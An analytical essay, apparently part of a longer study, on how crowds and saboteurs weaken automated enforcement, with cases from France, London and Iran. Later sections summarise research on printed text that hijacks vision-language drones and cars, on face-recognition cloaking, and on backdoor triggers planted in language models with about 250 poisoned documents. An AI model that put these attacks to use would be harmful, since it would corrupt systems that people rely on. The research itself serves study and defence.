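Forces News reports that Justin Bronk of RUSI credits Russia with the world's best counter-drone capabilities, with jamming systems at every level of its ground forces. Jajcay's 31% is a loss rate against that kind of opponent. Protesters have far less equipment, so the loss rate for a police drone over a march would probably be a small fraction of that.

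The law widens the gap. American law bans the sale and use of jammers, and offenders risk heavy fines and prison. In Britain, deliberately interfering with wireless signals can lead to up to two years in prison. A jammer is also a powerful transmitter, so the police can trace it. In an otherwise law-abiding crowd, it exposes its user just as a mask exposes the only person wearing one.

Many commercial drones can use the same mobile networks that marchers use to find one another, share video of arrests and call ambulances, so jamming the shared frequencies would cut off the marchers as well as the drone. Jajcay saw a similar problem in the military, when his team couldn't fly for hours because its own side had switched on its jammers. A ruler who shut down the mobile network to disrupt a protest would also cut off any machine that depends on it.

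The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, lists Sudanese militias and Mexican cartels among the reported users of fibre-optic drones, which are controlled by cable and so avoid radio jamming. An armed movement with foreign suppliers may therefore resemble an army more than a crowd, and a tester should describe it separately.

### Cones, fires and crowded networks

Driverless cars offer better evidence than the war does of how machines fare among civilians, because they share streets with people who may dislike them. In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars run by Waymo and Cruise. The cars stopped, switched on their hazard lights and stayed put until somebody took the cone away, because they had no driver to get out and do it. Placing a cone caused no damage and required no knowledge of the software.

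The protest failed in its immediate aim, as California's regulator voted three to one on 10 August to let both companies expand their paid services. The method worked, but nobody published how many cars the group stopped or for how long, so its cost to the companies is unknown.

The following night about ten Cruise cars stopped in the city's North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said that phones at a music festival several miles away had overloaded the network its staff used to communicate with the cars. If that explanation is right, thousands of people unintentionally disabled the cars by using their phones. A large march would load the network in the same way.

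In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and the outage triggered so many requests at once that there were too few workers to answer them promptly. Some cars waited in the road for a reply, and Waymo suspended its service.

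During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles on 8 June 2025, people set fire to at least five Waymo cars. Waymo then withdrew its cars from the city centre, so the fires took more cars out of the area than they destroyed. The withdrawal is weak evidence about how an enforcer would respond, because a ruler might accept far greater losses than a taxi company before withdrawing and would have armed guards or other machines nearby. The fires are better evidence of what a crowd will do to an unattended machine when people think they are unlikely to be arrested.

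Security robots have fared little better. In 2017 a San Francisco animal charity used one to patrol the pavement around its building, where homeless people had been camping. Within about a week people had put a tarpaulin over it, knocked it over and smeared barbecue sauce on its sensors. In 2023 New York's police tried a patrol robot that couldn't climb stairs in the Times Square subway station. Officers accompanied it, and the police retired it after a few months.

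People have interfered with police drones mainly by using laser pens and guns. In November 2019 protesters in Santiago pointed dozens of laser pens at a Chilean police drone, which then came down. It is unclear from the video whether the light blinded its sensors or the pilot chose to land. In 2021 a man in Florida shot down a sheriff's drone that was helping deputies at a suspected burglary, and federal prosecutors charged him. Police fly drones many thousands of times a year, and news reports mention only the flights that go wrong, so these two cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The large Predator drones that the US border agency flew over Los Angeles during the 2025 protests were far above the reach of either method.

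### Misleading the camera

If autonomy makes a machine's camera matter more, people evading the machine have more reason to mislead the camera. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested machines that make decisions with a vision-language model, which can also read text in the picture. They placed printed words in the camera's view and measured how often the machine followed the words instead of its task. The best attacks succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases for a drone picking out an object to track, 81.8% for a driverless car and 68.1% for a drone choosing where to land. This weakness comes with the more capable model, since a detector that can't read is immune to the attack.

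Taowen Wang, Cheng Han and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested models that turn pictures and an instruction directly into a robot's movements. A computed patch in the robot's view reduced its success at simulated tasks by up to 100%. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2026), in *FlyTrap*, used a printed pattern to make person-following drones, including commercial ones in flight, misjudge the distance and come too close. They warn that an attacker could then capture the drone or make it crash.

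The "up to" figures are the best case for the attacker, and most of these tests were simulated. Simulation overstated how well the face paint and the outfit designed to evade thermal cameras worked. The attackers also often knew things about the model that a protester would not. Still, printed words may lose less of their effect outside simulation than computed patterns do, because they don't need exact colours or angles.

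### Scoring the results

A test that records only whether the machine failed would give the same score to a car stopped by a traffic cone on its bonnet and a drone that strikes a bystander. Tests should score at least four results separately, and one attempt can produce several of them.

| Result | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Machine lost | Waymo cars burned in Los Angeles | Replacement cost per completed mission |
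| Mission delayed | Drones grounded for hours by jamming | Minutes lost, and whether the order still mattered afterwards |
| Wrong target hit | A tracking drone that follows misleading words | Wrong people or objects reached for each right one |
| Operator forced to step in | Cones on driverless cars | Staff minutes, on the street and remote |

Losing machines may be the least important effect of obstruction. Russia's Shahed strike drones hit their targets less than 10% of the time between September 2022 and December 2024, yet CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* judges them the most cost-effective munition in Russia's arsenal. If a machine costs c and completes its mission with probability p, each success costs the ruler c / p on average. At $35,000 per drone and a 10% hit rate, each hit costs $350,000. Plichta's peer-reviewed *Precise mass in action* likewise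 found that Ukraine's one-way drones imposed severe costs on Russia despite their vulnerability to air defences. Protesters who destroy nine in ten machines therefore won't necessarily defeat a ruler who can afford the losses.

How much a delay matters depends on the order being carried out. A drone that arrives two hours late to photograph marchers may find nobody, but a blocked road can still be cleared the next morning.

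Targeting errors can have much worse consequences in a street than on a battlefield. Drone operators in Ukraine accept a "reasonable radius" around the intended point. One manufacturer claims a precision of about 90 centimetres, which is good enough for hitting a truck. In a crowd of two people per square metre, a circle of that radius contains about five people. A ruler may not care about the other four, but they and their families will, and more people may then resist.

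How often a person has to step in is the most direct measure of whether the ruler still needs human cooperation. Suppose 300 people each obstruct two machines an hour, and each obstruction occupies a member of staff for 15 minutes, including travel. The 600 obstructions an hour would keep 150 staff busy at all times, however good the software is. The ruler can arrest the people obstructing the machines, but that also takes staff or working machines. Remote and on-street help need separate counts, because a ruler can hire remote staff in another country, while staff who lift cones off machines have to stand in the crowd.

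## Estimating the effect of sabotage and mass refusal

The driverless cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles faced angry people for a night or a few weeks. An AI enforcer would have to keep working for years among people who could come back every night, and nobody has tested one under those conditions. But governments have run large automated enforcement systems that many people attacked or ignored. Researchers can treat those attacks and refusals as natural experiments, in which events outside the researchers' control weaken enforcement in some places or periods and not in others.

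The useful measurements are the share of devices out of action, how long repairs take, violations, revenue, arrests, and the share of people who eventually obey. Each can mislead when used on its own.

### Counting France's broken cameras

France began fining drivers by automatic camera in November 2003 and had 4,428 cameras of all kinds by 2018. On 1 July 2018 the government cut the speed limit on two-way rural roads without a central barrier from 90 to 80 km/h. Many rural drivers saw this as a hidden tax, and attacks on cameras increased. The attacks peaked between November 2018 and March 2019, during the gilets jaunes (yellow vests) protests.

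Estimates of the damage range from 25% to 80% of fixed cameras, mainly because they count different things. The Independent's *Gilets jaunes protesters 'destroy over half of speed cameras' in France* reported that in December 2018, 250 of 3,275 cameras were beyond repair and another 1,500 had stopped working, or 53% together. Christophe Castaner, then interior minister, said almost 60% in January 2019. Weeks later he said 75%, but The Local quotes him as including every camera that people had "either destroyed, deteriorated, attacked or put out of action". That total would still include a camera that was painted over and cleaned two days later.

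The interior ministry later rejected its own minister's figure of 75%. Christophe Naegelen cited the figure in a parliamentary question, *Sécurité routière*, and the ministry replied in 2021 that vandals had destroyed 25% of the cameras between January 2018 and March 2019. It added that 83% of the damage was paint, that crews cleaned each painted camera within three days, and that the great majority of cameras stayed in service throughout.

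A national average also hides large local differences, so it would be of little use to a ruler who had lost control of one region. The Truth About Cars' *Protesters Have Damaged or Destroyed a Majority of France's Speed Cameras* (2019) reports that more than 90% of the cameras in Vaucluse, in the south, went out of service.

### How long a camera stays broken

If a camera works for U days on average between attacks and then stays broken for D days, it is available U / (U + D) of the time. A camera that works for 30 days between attacks is available 91% of the time if crews clean it in three days, but 8% of the time if it takes a year to replace.

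The ministry's reply to Fabien Gouttefarde, in *Dégradations des radars automatiques* (2018), lists 24,160 cases of light damage, 1,948 heavily vandalised cameras and 1,663 destroyed ones from January 2017 to January 2021. If each case of light damage put a camera out of action for three days, about 50 would have been out at any one time. If each destroyed camera was missing for a year, the figure for destruction is about 415, although it made up only 6% of the incidents. A year is probably too short, because crews finished removing the wrecks in December 2019 and finished replacing them outside the motorways a year later.

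The three-day figure is hard to reconcile with the December count. If each repair took three days, people would have had to disable about 500 cameras a day to keep 1,500 out of action at once. A month at that rate would account for nearly two thirds of all the light damage recorded in four years. Either the 1,500 included cameras that crews had already repaired, or the crews fell behind when the attacks were heaviest. The second possibility matters more to a ruler, because repair times measured in quiet years would then not predict repair times during an uprising.

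The annual averages show a smaller effect than either count. More than 92% of French cameras are available in a normal year. The Connexion's *Vandalism blamed for huge fall in speed cash in France* reports that availability fell from 93% in 2017 to 75% in 2019.

### Whether drivers sped up

The best study of the episode is *Évaluation de la politique publique de sécurité routière* (2021), by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes. It made use of the fact that a camera covered with a tarpaulin or paint can't photograph number plates, so speeding drivers go unpunished, but its radar usually goes on measuring their speed.

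The auditors used daily data from all fixed speed cameras in mainland France from January 2016 to March 2019. For each month and each département (roughly a county), they compared the share of cameras available with how far speeding drivers exceeded the limit. People drove faster when fewer cameras worked. Speeding rose most in the départements where people had destroyed the most cameras, with a sharp peak in December 2018. Small excesses became less common and large ones more common.

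This is good evidence that visible damage to an enforcement system changes how people behave, but it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the damage. The auditors acknowledge that drivers already tended to go faster where cameras weren't working before the crisis. Départements where people burn cameras may also be the ones where people are angriest about speed limits and might have driven faster anyway. Burnt-out cameras record no speeds, so the results come from sites where vandals did less damage.

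Counts of offences suggested that speeding had fallen, although drivers near the broken cameras were going faster. Automatic cameras recorded 16.6 million speeding offences in 2017 and 13.7 million in 2018, a fall of 17%. The police also recorded fewer, 0.7 million compared with 0.8 million.

The Cour des comptes seems to have read too much into one of these counts. Since 2017, French law has punished companies that refuse to say which employee was driving a company car. The share of companies that named the driver rose from about 10% to about 80%, and recorded offences by company vehicles fell by nearly 17% between 2017 and 2018. The Cour des comptes attributed the fall to better driving by employees, but offences fell by the same proportion among all drivers that year, when many of the cameras were out of action.

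*Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence* (2026) describes a similar problem. After penalties for speeding increased, fines from mobile cameras fell, which could mean that drivers slowed down. But more drivers also transferred their fines to somebody else. Cameras that issue no fines also don't appear in data on fines, so a camera that everyone obeys looks the same as one that was never deployed.

### What the damage cost

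The cost estimates differ as much as the damage estimates. The Local's *Dozens of France's new 'invincible' speed cameras have already been vandalised* gives the road safety agency's figures of €60 million for repairs and €300 million in lost fines. The Connexion's *France speed camera damage 'cost €660m and death rise'* counts only lost fines, which it puts at €209 million for 2018 and up to €455 million for 2019.

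Those losses are shortfalls against an ambitious 2019 budget, which expected €1.04 billion when the record, set in 2017, was €824.7 million. Measured against 2017, the €500–600 million that officials were then predicting for 2019 would be a loss of €225–325 million. The ministry later gave 2019 revenue as €760 million, which would make the loss much smaller. But that figure may cover more kinds of income, because it is higher than the €719 million implied for 2018, even though a finance report to France's National Assembly called the fall in 2019 unprecedented.

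For a ruler, the cost of each recorded offence is more informative than lost revenue. According to the Cour des comptes, it rose from €13.31 in 2017 to €18.70 in 2018 because spending went up by 16% while the cameras recorded 18% fewer offences. This 40% increase came before most of the destruction.

### Whether sabotage killed people

In January 2019, 3.9% more people died on French roads than a year earlier, and Castaner said there was a "direct link" with the damaged cameras. In February the increase was 17.1%, or 37 more deaths than in February 2018. The government's road safety observatory thought the damage could have contributed, and described a "carnival atmosphere" in which drivers had stopped paying attention to the rules. John Lichfield, in *Why the yellow vests are accountable for over 100 deaths in France*, calculated that the movement had "killed" at least 110 people since November.

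The February figures are weaker evidence than they look. They imply about 216 deaths in February 2018 and 253 in February 2019. If deaths occur independently, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in eleven. February 2019 was also exceptionally sunny, which may have brought out more cyclists. Laurent Carnis, a road safety researcher, told The Connexion that the destruction had "without doubt" made the roads more dangerous, but that measuring the effect would require accounting for every other factor.

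An earlier study, Blais and Carnis (2015), helps check whether the claim is plausible. It linked the introduction of the French cameras to a 19.7% fall in traffic deaths. If switching off the whole network immediately reversed that fall, deaths would rise by about 25%. Losing a quarter of the cameras would then add about 6%, or some 17 deaths a month, and losing half would add about 35. Lichfield's figure of 110 deaths over four months is 27 or 28 a month, which is within that range. But drivers may keep slowing down for a while after a camera breaks, in which case the true number would be lower.

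However, annual road deaths fell by nine from 2018 to 2019, to the lowest total of any year up to then, even though more cameras were out of action in 2019. In another parliamentary question, *Impact de la politique répressive sur la sécurité routière*, Alain Bruneel noted that the years with the fewest working cameras also had the fewest deaths, and doubted that the cameras did much good.

He left out the new speed limit. Cerema's *Lowering the speed limit to 80 km/h* (2020), an evaluation by a state agency for transport and planning, found that deaths on the affected roads fell by 12% relative to the rest of the network, with an estimated error of 3.6%. That is 331 fewer deaths over 18 months than in the reference period. Average speeds fell by 3.3 km/h and stayed down until December 2019, even though 58% of car drivers still exceeded 80 km/h.

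The lower speed limit and the broken cameras could therefore have had opposite effects on deaths in the same months. The Cour des comptes considers it impossible to say how many lives the cameras save, because so many causes combine in a fatal accident. The evidence that sabotage led to faster driving is much stronger than the evidence for any number of deaths attributed to sabotage.

### How the replacements fared

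France replaced the wrecked cameras with turret cameras, which sit on tall masts where vandals can't easily reach them. The Local reported in 2019 that people had damaged or burned eight of the first 14 in the Aude département. In Savoie, vandals burned one of six overnight and damaged two more before they were fully in service. The turrets were still vulnerable, at least where anger was greatest, though the news tends to cover such cases. A ministry reply published by the Assemblée nationale mentions plans to strengthen the masts and says that police now had surveillance cameras to watch the worst-hit sites.

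The number of attacks later fell. In *Sur l'ampleur de dégradation des radars* (2023), its reply to Gisèle Lelouis, the ministry says that damage in 2022 was close to its 2016 level. Taller masts may have helped, but by then the protests had ended and the government had eased the 80 km/h limit. The Connexion's *Tough new radars brought in as 80kph limit is eased* describes the two changes happening together, so nobody can tell from the totals which of them reduced the damage.

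The Connexion's *Drop in French radar fine income in 2024 after damage to cameras* reports that during farmers' protests in 2024 the share of available cameras fell from 88% to 81%, and fines from fixed cameras fell from 16.8 million to 14.2 million. The damage was milder than in 2019, but it came after five years of rebuilding.

### London's emissions zone

In its ultra low emission zone (ULEZ), London charges drivers £12.50 a day to use a vehicle that doesn't meet its emissions standards, and it identifies these vehicles with cameras that read number plates. The city extended the zone to all its boroughs on 29 August 2023. Guernsey Press' *Ulez cameras vandalised and stolen with 987 crimes recorded in seven months* reports 767 cases of damage and 220 thefts. Police had charged three people, though prosecutors later dropped one of the cases, and had arrested and bailed two more.

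Yet 97.1% of vehicles seen driving in London in 2025 met the ULEZ standards, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor hails success of London-wide ULEZ scrappage scheme* (2025). That figure alone does not show that camera enforcement succeeded despite the vandalism.

But the figure measures the share of vehicles that meet the standard, not how well enforcement works. A driver who pays the charge every day for an old van obeys the law but counts as non-compliant. The figure rose from 39% in February 2017 to 91.6% in June 2023, before the expansion, so about nine tenths of the increase came before the wave of sabotage. Drivers replace old vehicles anyway, and in the latest round the city paid £210 million to speed this up, which removed or upgraded about 53,000 cars and vans. Owners who have replaced an old van comply whether or not the cameras work.

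Sabotage could even raise the measured compliance rate, if vandals break cameras mainly in places where older vehicles are common. If the cameras recorded non-compliant vehicles only half as often as others, the true compliance rate would be 94.4% rather than 97.1%. There would be nearly twice as many offenders as measured, but the large majority of vehicles would still comply.

The charge can also be enforced with imperfect cameras. If cameras catch only one journey day in three, someone who drives an old car on 250 days a year without paying would owe about £7,500 a year at the reduced penalty of £90, far more than many used cars cost. A Facebook group of more than 40,000 people urged drivers not to pay the daily fee. The calculation changes if a driver also refuses to pay the penalty, because someone then has to collect the money.

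The city also mounted cameras on vans, which vandals had to find before attacking. The protection was limited, since people sprayed black paint on the camera of at least one van.

### Iran's headscarf cameras

A fairly small number of people attacked the devices in France and London, while in Iran very large numbers of women broke the rule itself in view of the cameras. Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. On 16 September 2022, Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests spread across the country, and many women stopped covering their hair.

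In April 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify and warn unveiled women. By mid-June, according to police figures relayed by Amnesty International, they had sent almost a million text messages about women seen unveiled in cars, ordered owners to take vehicles off the road in about 133,000 cases, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. They confiscated only about one car for every 500 warnings; sending a text costs almost nothing, while confiscating a car requires someone to find and remove it.

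A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the Iranian state had since added drones over Tehran and the south of the country, face recognition at the entrance to a Tehran university, and an app called Nazer, which police and approved members of the public use to report the number plates of cars carrying unveiled women. The registered owner then receives a warning, even if somebody else was driving. Because the app depends on informers, the state still needs people's cooperation.

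The government's policy changed direction several times. Morality patrols became much rarer after the 2022 protests but returned in July 2023. Parliament passed a much harsher headscarf law that September, and in April 2024 the police again sent many officers onto the streets in a new campaign. In December 2024, the Supreme National Security Council stopped the harsher law just before it was due to take effect. President Masoud Pezeshkian had questioned whether it could work and warned of unrest. By 2025 bare heads were common in Tehran, and that October an official there announced plans for about 80,000 volunteers to promote the dress code.

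The state had cameras, drones, an app and phone records, but it still planned to send tens of thousands of enforcers into the streets. This is the most direct evidence in any of these cases that automated enforcement didn't replace people, though it comes from officials' announcements and the observations of visitors and reporters. The police figures cover the state's actions but not the rate of compliance. A decision to hold back a law may also reflect fear of another uprising as much as any failure of the cameras.

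### What separates the cases

| | France | London | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Keep to the speed limit | Drive a cleaner vehicle or pay | Cover the hair |
| Main form of resistance | Attacks on cameras, then faster driving | Attacks on cameras, refusal to pay | Open refusal |
| People needed for it to work | Few to break cameras | Few to break cameras | Very many |
| Chances to catch one offender | One at each known site | Several a day | Many, including informers |
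| Work left to humans | Repair, policing of sites | Repair, arrests, collection | Patrols, informing, seizing cars |
| Cost of obeying | Small, though drivers overestimate it | None for most, a vehicle for the rest | No money, but a principle |
| Result | Faster driving, a rebuilt network, a softer limit | 97.1% of vehicles compliant | Widespread refusal, harsher law suspended |

Redundant cameras help much more against some offences than others. An old van is non-compliant all day, and one sighting is enough to charge its owner. Even if 90% of cameras are broken at random, roughly the share in Vaucluse, a van that passes six of them still has a 47% chance of meeting one that works. A speeding driver breaks the law only for moments at a time and can slow down at a site that still works. France got around this partly by using mobile cameras, which rose from 904 to 950 between 2018 and 2019,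 while its ordinary fixed speed cameras fell from 1,989 to 1,291.

Repair takes few people. The light damage in France averaged about 17 cases a day over four years. If a crew of two can clean four cameras a day, that would take eight or nine people, and even ten times as many attacks would take fewer than a hundred. A ruler might therefore replace thousands of traffic officers with a small number of technicians. They would be easy to identify and would work in the open, near people who had just attacked the equipment, so police would have to protect them unless machines could do that too. In July 2025 London police arrested eight people on suspicion of conspiring to destroy ULEZ cameras, and the Metropolitan Police's *Eight arrests for conspiracy to destroy ULEZ cameras* alleges that one of them had threatened a team sent to repair a camera.

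Sabotage can work with far fewer people than mass refusal. A few hundred vandals can weaken enforcement for millions of drivers, who benefit without risking anything. Refusal protects people only if enough of them join in, as in Budapest, where so many marched that an enforcer could not have dealt with them all.

The burden people feel in obeying, rather than the measured burden, may explain most of the difference between London and the other two. The lower French limit added one second per kilometre, or 50 seconds on a 50-kilometre journey, according to Cerema, but drivers in its surveys thought they lost more than two minutes. Wearing a headscarf takes almost no time or money, yet many women risked fines, confiscated cars and arrest by refusing, because they objected to being ordered to wear one. A ban on protest resembles the headscarf rule more than the emissions charge, since the people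 it targets object to the order itself and can't comply by buying something. London's 97.1% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would obey such a ban if only cameras enforced it.

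## Assessing poisoned data and floods of false reports

When people break a camera or ignore a headscarf rule in public, the ruler can see that enforcement has failed. People can also attack an enforcer's data from home, often without anyone noticing. Researchers and reporters call several kinds of data attacks "poisoning", and a test has to treat them separately because the ruler can respond at a different moment in each.

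| What people do | What goes wrong if it works | When the ruler can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Alter their own photographs before posting them | A face recogniser learns the wrong face for them | Any time after they post, by changing the recogniser |
| Corrupt data that a developer collects from the public | A model learns a behaviour its developer didn't intend | Before training, by choosing the data, or later, by retraining |
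| Fill a reporting channel with false entries | True reports get lost among false ones | As reports arrive, by filtering them or closing the channel |

### Photographs altered before posting

Some companies build face databases by copying photographs from the web. By 2020 Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police, had collected more than 3 billion. Two free tools let people alter their photographs slightly before posting them, so that the copies in a database no longer match a street camera's picture of their bare face. Masks and makeup instead change what the camera sees.

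*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) starts from a photograph x of the user, say Alice, and a photograph t of somebody who looks very different. Let Φ(x) be the template that a recogniser computes from x. The Fawkes software searches for a change δ that brings Φ(x + δ) as close as possible to Φ(t), while keeping the visible size of δ under a fixed limit. People still see Alice in the altered picture, but a recogniser trained on many such pictures attaches her name to the wrong templates. When a camera photographs her real face, the recogniser therefore returns the name of whoever has the closest template.

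Shan and colleagues reported that this protected users at least 95% of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) then compared Fawkes with a rival tool of the same name. LowKey pushes the template as far as it can from Alice's original, rather than toward a second person's. It does this on four recognition models at once, with a penalty for visible damage to the picture. Using several models makes the alteration more likely to work on a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

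They altered all the stored pictures of 100 of the 530 celebrities in their test. For Amazon's service, the database also held a million pictures of other people. The table gives the percentage of new, unaltered photographs of those 100 celebrities that each service matched correctly.

| Stored pictures | Amazon, closest match | Amazon, among the 50 closest | Microsoft, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
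| Unaltered | 93.7 | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| Altered with Fawkes | 77.5 | 94.9 | 74.2 |
| Altered with LowKey | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.1 |

Cherepanova and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between the two verdicts on Fawkes to its original test, which used only 50 stored pictures on the commercial services. They had a competing tool to promote, but later work by other researchers also found Fawkes weak. The middle column matters for police, who can look through 50 candidates themselves. An AI enforcer with no officer to check the candidates depends on the closest match, so Fawkes would have hindered it somewhat more than it hinders a detective.

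### Why the ruler has the last move

LowKey's apparent success for its users was measured against the recognisers of early 2021. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no such tool can give lasting protection, because of the order in which the two sides act.

Alice alters a photograph of herself to fool face recognition and posts it, and a company copies it. She can't change the company's copy afterwards, but the company can choose a recogniser now, or a better one a year later, and run it on everything it has already collected. Her alteration therefore has to fool every recogniser that anyone builds for as long as her face stays recognisable, and software trained on pictures of a person aged 20 can still identify them at 30. She can't recover by using a better tool on new photographs, since the company can ignore those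 and keep using the old ones.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both of the company's options. An ordinary recogniser made errors on 8% of pictures of unprotected people and on 55% to 77% of pictures of people who had used one of the tools. The researchers then ran the publicly available tools on photographs of other celebrities and trained the recogniser to treat the altered and unaltered versions as the same person. Its error rate for protected people fell to the rate for unprotected people. They also trained a detector that found altered pictures with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, so it raised almost no false alarms and missed almost no altered pictures. Using one of the tools could therefore make a person stand out.

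A company that knew nothing about the tools could succeed by waiting for newer recognisers. An updated Fawkes came out in April 2021 and failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. LowKey defeated MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP model that the researchers had adapted to faces. Against one recogniser, the new Fawkes worked on every picture when a person had used it from the start, but the recogniser's error rate was only 6% when half of the person's pictures carried the older version's alterations.

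A single unaltered photograph also weakened the protection greatly. If 100 pictures of someone are online and each has an independent 2% chance of having escaped alteration, perhaps because a friend posted it, the chance that all were altered is only 13%.

The experiments used tidy celebrity pictures and only one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. But only the closest match counted, which favours the user. The argument about timing depends on neither choice, but it does require that recognisers keep improving and that the company keeps the pictures. Both have been true so far.

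Radiya-Dixit and colleagues contrast this with disguises worn in person, where the wearer acts last and can adapt to the software in use that day. That advantage lasts only if the ruler has to decide on the spot, because a disguise recorded in stored footage can't be changed later, just as a posted photograph can't.

Research on a related problem has strengthened the timing argument since 2025. Artists alter their pictures with Glaze and Nightshade, tools from the Chicago laboratory that made Fawkes, to keep image generators from learning from their work. In *LightShed* (2025), Hanna Foerster and colleagues trained software on pictures with and without such alterations. The software detected Nightshade's alterations more than 99% of the time, could largely remove them, and also worked on tools it hadn't been trained on. This evidence is about paintings, but Fawkes and LowKey make the same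 kind of change.

A government can more simply use its own photographs, since people cannot run Fawkes on their custody pictures. Passport photographs have been a partial exception, because some countries let applicants bring their own. In 2018 the Berlin art group Peng! announced that a member had obtained a genuine German passport using a picture that blended her face with that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Since May 2025, Germany has required applicants to have the picture taken at the passport office or by a registered photographer who sends it directly to the authorities.

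### Planting a behaviour in a language model

An enforcer might use a language model to read tips, posts or intercepted messages. Developers train these models on huge amounts of public text, which anyone can add to. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text an attacker would have to add to corrupt a model. The study came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount for a large model.

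Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

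They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model on chosen examples. Here the trigger made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely changed when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study doesn't show that a hostile population could easily disable an enforcer, even though one person could write 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned models worked normally without the trigger phrase, so somebody would have to include it in the enforcer's input each time. A phrase hidden in a false tip might spoil the handling of that tip, but it would do nothing to a camera that only detects faces. Gibberish output is also easy to notice, and the ruler can then search for the phrase and block it.

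Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the behaviour survives the safety training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also leave open whether subtler behaviours, such as letting a particular person through a checkpoint, would need more documents. A ruler also doesn't have to train on the open web. Police records and passport photographs are harder for outsiders to alter, and text collected before the resistance began can't contain the resistance's documents.

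The low number also means that a million people have little advantage over one, so access matters much more than the size of the population. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. One disloyal contractor could plant a trigger that works on every copy of the model, a shared failure that a crowd could not easily cause. The study is therefore more relevant to a ruler's dependence on the people who build the enforcer than to dependence on the public.

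### How large a group has to be

The number of people who coordinate matters more when a system keeps learning from the people it watches. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) asked what share of those people would have to coordinate to steer the system. Their main examples are gig workers and the platforms that rank them, but the mathematics applies to any classifier trained on people's records.

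Suppose a ruler trains a classifier on one post from each citizen, labelled "suspicious" or "harmless". A group of citizens agrees to put an unusual spelling, the signal, into their posts and to get those posts labelled harmless. They hope the classifier will then treat any post with that spelling as harmless.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this invented example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of the population in the group | Unknown |
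| S | Share of ordinary posts that the classifier would call harmless if they carried the signal | 90% wanted |
| ξ | Share of ordinary posts that already carry the signal | 0.1% |
| Δ | Among ordinary posts with the signal, the share with the commonest label minus the share labelled harmless | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, restate the result in a form that covers several groups. For one group, and a classifier that makes the best possible use of its data, it becomes

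S ≥ 1 − ξΔ(1 − α) / α.

Setting S to the level the group wants and solving for α gives a group size that is certain to be enough, α = ξΔ / (1 − S + ξΔ). Here that is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or about 0.9% of the population, though a smaller group might also succeed. This size rises if the classifier departs a little from the best possible one. With a departure of 0.05 on the scale that Battiloro and colleagues use, it is 1.1%.

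The rarity of the signal has the largest effect. The group needs 8.3% of the population if one ordinary post in 100 already contains the spelling, but only 0.009%, or 90 people in a million, if one in 100,000 does.

That calculation lets the group choose its own labels, but in a police state the police would do the labelling. Members could then add the signal only to posts that the police were going to label harmless anyway. In this case, (1 − 2p) / p replaces Δ in the formula, where p is the smallest chance that any post, however suspicious it looks, gets the harmless label. If p is 5%, this number is 18 instead of 0.9, and the group needs about 15% of the population, roughly 17 times the share it needs when it chooses the labels.

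Experiments by Hardt and colleagues show a similar gap. They trained a language model to tag IT freelancers' résumés with skills, using 25,000 résumés and more than 2,000 training runs. A group that could change both text and labels succeeded with fewer than 125 résumés, under 0.5% of the data. A group that could change only the text needed about 10% of the résumés that already had its target skill, or 1% to 5% of all the data. Even then, it could get the skill onto the model's list but couldn't reliably make it the top choice.

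Replacing some labels with random ones made the text-only method work much better, because it weakened the genuine patterns competing with the signal. This suggests that one kind of resistance could make another more effective. If police labelled posts partly based on public tips, a flood of false tips would add the kind of noise that lets a small group plant a signal.

### What a group needs besides numbers

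A group resisting a ruler would have trouble calculating how many members it needs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, point out that members don't know quantities such as ξ and Δ, and may put themselves at risk by altering their data before they know whether it will work. They propose that members pool their records to estimate the unknowns. In their simulations, the group's absolute size mattered as well as its share, because more records give better estimates, so a national system could be more exposed than a town's to a group with the same 1% share. But pooling records creates a list of members that the police could seize.

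Groups can also interfere with each other. Suppose two groups, each with 1% of the population, want opposite labels and use overlapping signals, so that half of each group's posts carry the other's signal. By the formula of Battiloro and colleagues, each group's guaranteed success falls from about 91% to 41%. The ruler's own agents could pose as the second group to cause this interference.

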